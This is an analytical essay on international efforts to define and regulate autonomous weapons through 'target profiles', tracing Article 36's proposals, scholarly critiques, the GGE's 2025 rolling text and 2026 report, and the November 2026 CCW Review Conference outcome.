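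In the November 2019 note, Article 36 repeats Moyes's challenge to these states to say what the law requires. It asks whether an army may use a weapon without knowing what else the weapon will identify as a target, and whether the users must set the number of strikes in an attack.

This challenge is fair, because Jensen and the ICRC disagree about whether the same rules require human judgement at all. But a treaty may not be necessary, since courts and military manuals could also clarify the law. The proposed duties would leave much of the disagreement unresolved, because they refer back to commanders' existing obligations. The case for new law is much clearer for the ban on targeting people, since Moyes himself says that existing law does not straightforwardly require one.

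### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

Sari examines one of the existing obligations in detail, the duty to verify targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. He divides it into four tasks: attackers must gather information about the target, assess how reliable the information is, decide how the law classifies the target, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they classified. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, makes his argument more briefly. It notes that the particular object a sensor has detected could be an ice-cream van, even if rocket launchers may be military objectives as a class.

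If the weapon selects its own target, there is no particular target before launch, so nobody can complete the last task by then. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation. The proportionality judgement also has to come later, since it depends on the target and its surroundings.

The ICRC takes the opposite view. It reserves legal judgements to humans, who must therefore make them at activation for every strike that might follow. Sari objects that this would make every autonomous weapon illegal, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. In his view, the law lets machines carry out part of the verification, or all of it if they are reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Where people can feasibly verify targets more reliably, the law generally requires them to do so.

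How much a machine contributes to verification depends partly on its target profile. The Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile radar signal, the same feature that defines the class of military objective it attacks. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses learned features to recognise targets. Those features are proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the verification is only as good as the match between them. Moyes worries about the same gap between profile and intent.

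Sari's objection to the ICRC is also a problem for Article 36's scheme, which expects commanders to make their legal judgements in advance. The group can reply that the law requires a judgement on each attack, and that one attack may include several strikes. A commander who has checked a small area thoroughly may know that everything there that matches the profile is a lawful target. But the more thorough the check, the closer the commander comes to having chosen the targets personally. Sari's objection is stronger in a larger area, where the weapon itself selects the targets.

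He sees three ways to comply after launch. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It can make the legal assessments itself, though he thinks current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. He thinks this last option is the least technically demanding, but it would need a profile of things that must not be hit, and Moyes distrusts such profiles.

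### Levels of control

Article 36 starts from the machine's profile, while Amoroso and Tamburrini start from what the human does. In their model of meaningful human control, people have three jobs. They catch the weapon's errors before civilians suffer, they remain answerable for war crimes, and they ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions over life and death. The two scholars distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the work of the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

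1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement after planning or activation.

Weapons would have to stay at level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception, which would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Defences that fire only at objects could run at level 4. Level 3 might be enough for attacks on people in a desert without civilians, since a person could still check for soldiers who had surrendered or could no longer fight. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the limits on space and time were tight enough that the decisions could still be traced to the operators.

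Article 36's scheme covers only levels 4 and 5, because at the other levels a person is supposed to assess the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model also covers software that picks targets for an officer to approve, which would be at level 3 and would need an exception.

The schemes also treat the Harpy differently. Article 36's rules could permit it if its users limit the area and duration of the search, because it attacks radars and users can understand its target profile. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that an enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital during the search, which can last up to nine hours in one version. Their default would require a person to choose the target. This is clearer than a duty to set suitable limits, but an army wanting to keep using the Harpy as designed would need other states to agree to an exception.

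## How states have used the idea in the Geneva talks

Diplomats were already using the term "target profiles" when Moyes published his paper in August 2019. Britain used it in a statement to the GGE that March, and the GGE's Chair put it in a draft in June. Both treated the target profile as one of several limits on how a weapon may operate. Moyes used it to determine both which weapons the rules cover and how armies may use them. A later document's use of the term therefore doesn't prove that its drafters took it from Article 36, and drafters can also adopt something like his scheme without the term.

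### Campaigners and the Red Cross

Stop Killer Robots' 2021 leaflet, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, repeats the scheme almost unchanged, with the same broad scope, two bans and duties for everything else. It also applies the scheme to real weapons. The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, would be illegal in the mode that fires automatically when it senses a person. Phalanx would stay legal under conditions, as would the Brimstone anti-tank missile when an army releases it to search a set area. But the leaflet has Article 36's imprint on the back, so it is poor evidence of independent support.

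The Stop Killer Robots campaign also used the term in its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021), which covers weapons whose target profiles "are intended to represent people" through proxies such as weight, heat-shape or movement. The word "intended" leaves the same gap as the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a mine.

The ICRC is a better test because it had its own account of autonomous weapons years before Moyes's paper. Sari traces that account to 2014, when the ICRC began to describe the weapons by their "critical functions". In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting a target as searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking it. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) quotes a later version that adds how the weapon works. After a person activates it, the weapon triggers a strike in response to sensor information and "on the basis of a generalized 'target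 profile'". This is very close to Moyes's definition, but the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because the term was already in diplomatic use.

The ICRC's latest position paper again describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. ICRC (2025) treats anti-personnel mines as a special case in a separate section. ICRC (2026) also argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after activation and its user can no longer predict what it will do. Article 36 wants a new ban on such weapons, but if the ICRC is right, existing law may already forbid some of them.

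### The rolling text of December 2025

From 2024 the GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, and its Chair circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

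The draft does not use the term "target profile", but the first clause under the characterization comes close to the idea. It keeps a system in scope even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

Sari's drafting history suggests why states needed the clause. In November 2024 the draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025 a system had to do all three, which narrowed the class. A government could then have argued that an officer who told the weapon to look for a certain type of vehicle had done part of the identifying or selecting, so the weapon was not autonomous. The parameters clause rules out that argument. Under it, as in Moyes's account, people describe the target and the machine finds the match.

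The draft's measures for human control also resemble Article 36's duties. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Article 36 wanted binding rules on these points and a ban on profiles that change themselves during use. The draft contained only recommendations, and the word "significantly" would allow smaller changes.

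Its prohibitions mostly restate existing law, such as the bans on attacking civilians and on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. None covers weapons that target people. But one of the recommended measures would have restricted the weapons to targeting "military objects", which on a plain reading excludes soldiers.

### Paragraph 25

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) quotes the new characterization in paragraph 25, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

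Hours before the adoption, the Chair stated for the record how delegates should read the paragraph. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the loss of life. On this reading, whether the paragraph covers a system does not depend on the designer's purpose, the system's primary function, or whether a particular use kills anyone.

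In the debate of 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China's delegate had taken the opposite position, proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The Chair answered that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, and gave the example of an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that proved very effective against tanks.

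The parameters clause stayed in the text with different wording. On the last day, the first sentence of subparagraph (a) still covered a system when people had determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", which is the paragraph's nearest equivalent to a target profile.

A second sentence, which the drafters first added in March 2026, takes a system out of scope if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, or a specific group of targets. Moyes makes a similar exception for missiles guided to an object that a person has picked, so single targets caused little difficulty, and delegates argued mainly about groups.

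Bangladesh feared that the phrase "specific group of targets" would exempt a machine that picks individual targets within a broad category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean that a human had determined each one. The Chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. On 4 September he gave a narrower reading of his own wording, under which a particular formation that the attackers have identified counts as a specific group, but a category or class within which the system decides what to strike does not. A weapon that attacks such a class therefore stays in scope.

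States also argued about timing. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels, which is also Article 36's argument for limiting area and duration. Following a proposal by Brazil, the Chair tried a version that excluded a weapon only if people had determined the target "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can fix the moment of impact in advance for ordinary missiles and torpedoes, because targets move. Turkey agreed and warned that the change would cover loitering munitions even when a person had designated the target. Britain had already suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and Brazil agreed.

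The reading that the Chair recorded on the last day depends on who determined the group, and he did not mention when they did so. If a commander identifies a column of ten army lorries at dawn and releases a weapon to find it, the weapon is outside the characterization on that reading, even if refugees' lorries have joined the column before the weapon reaches it at noon. France argued that such exclusions leave no legal void, since international humanitarian law applies to every weapon. But the report's additional measures apply only to weapons within the characterization.

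### Control, people and limits on use

The draft that went into the final session listed specific measures under a paragraph on human judgement and control. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which commented on that draft in August, the ICRC called these measures essential. Singapore told delegates on 31 August that the draft already dealt with geographical scope, duration, scale and types of targets, and that it saw no need to put timing into the characterization as well.

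States can dispute how much these provisions require. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also stated for the record that a system may act autonomously within mission parameters a human has authorised in advance.

The Chair also removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

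The ICRC complained that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, which is its sharpest difference from Article 36's scheme. The ICRC also complained that the drafters had removed an earlier limit on targets, which it understood as a restriction to military objectives by nature. Its example was a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank or a warship is much less likely to change status this way.

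The ICRC proposed a ban in two parts. The first would cover weapons designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers them, a phrase from the Mine Ban Treaty. The second would cover weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first part is wider than the campaign's 2021 wording, which depends on what designers intended, because it also covers how armies use a weapon. The Chair did not mention such a ban when he went through his main changes to the draft on 3 September.

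### Three weapons under two definitions

Paragraph 25 and Moyes's definition overlap a good deal but use different criteria. Moyes's is whether sensor data trigger force without a person assessing them. Paragraph 25 doesn't mention sensors, and its criterion is what a system can do.

| Element | Pressure mine | Ship's missile defence | Networked strike system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moyes: sensor data meet a target profile | Yes, a weight | Yes, such as a radar signature and speed | Yes, if the network relies on sensors |
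| Moyes: no person assesses the data first | Yes | Yes, in automatic operation | Only if nobody approves the strike |
| Paragraph 25: identifies, selects and engages | Disputed | Yes | Yes, between several machines |
| Paragraph 25: can do so without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has an automatic mode |
| Paragraph 25: capable of causing death | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the characterization covers mines depends on how states read "identifying" and "selecting". Sari, who thinks that a simple mine merely reacts, reports that the GGE has treated mines as a matter for the CCW's Amended Protocol II. On 31 August, Britain also wanted to avoid covering munitions already in use, and it named mines among them. But the characterization contains no exception for mines. One with a fuze that distinguishes a tank from a lorry looks hard to exclude on the wording alone, so states would have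 to rely on a shared understanding that mines are not covered, or write an exception later.

Missile defences fall within both definitions. Czechia warned against a text that automatically covered them, and asked the GGE to distinguish between setting target parameters and determining a specific target. But on the Chair's reading, that distinction would keep a Phalanx gun in scope, because its crew set the parameters and then let the system find whichever missile arrives. The gun's defensive purpose doesn't take it out of scope either, because a gun that can shoot down a missile can also kill an aircraft's crew.

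The two definitions differ most over the networked system. In one example, a drone films a road, a server finds a rocket launcher in the pictures, and a battery several kilometres away fires at it. If no person checks the pictures, both definitions cover the system. If an officer examines them and approves each strike, the system falls outside Moyes's definition on that occasion, but paragraph 25 still covers it if the same machines could have fired without the officer. An inspector can check a system's capability more easily than an officer's diligence, but a definition based on capability also covers equipment that armies may never use autonomously.

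Sari's main criticisms concern this kind of system. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which he takes to mean necessary for the weapon to operate. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair thought "operating together" meant the same thing in simpler language. Sari doubts this, because machines can operate together much more loosely. In a network, one sensor may find the target today and a different one tomorrow, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

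He also argues in his EJIL:Talk! article that the word "capable" could cover individual sensors or analysis software merely because they might contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might then require states to carry out weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. This criticism seems weaker than the first. In the adopted sentence, the combination as a whole must be capable of killing, and a sensor that never operates with a weapon is not part of such a combination. But the sentence does not specify how often, or how closely, machines must work together to count as a combination.

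The looser wording could also affect software that recommends targets. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the rolling text would not cover AI that only supports human decisions, and Australia told the GGE that it read the draft the same way. That reading still holds where a person must approve every strike. If the same software can also pass targets straight to a weapon, the looser wording makes it easier to treat the software and the weapon as one system.

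### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report left open whether its elements would become a treaty, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up that question in November. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Midway through the conference, its count of states in favour of a binding instrument reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027.

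The United States was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to a Swiss news report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia was among those holding up agreement as the talks ran past their 20 November deadline, The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Turkey had told the GGE in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

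Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the outcome, quotes the mandate as "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and reports that Russia had refused the word "negotiate".

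Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward because states would now begin drafting. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since states have agreed to work on an instrument after the GGE spent three years on its elements, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Under the consensus rule, any state can still block a binding text.
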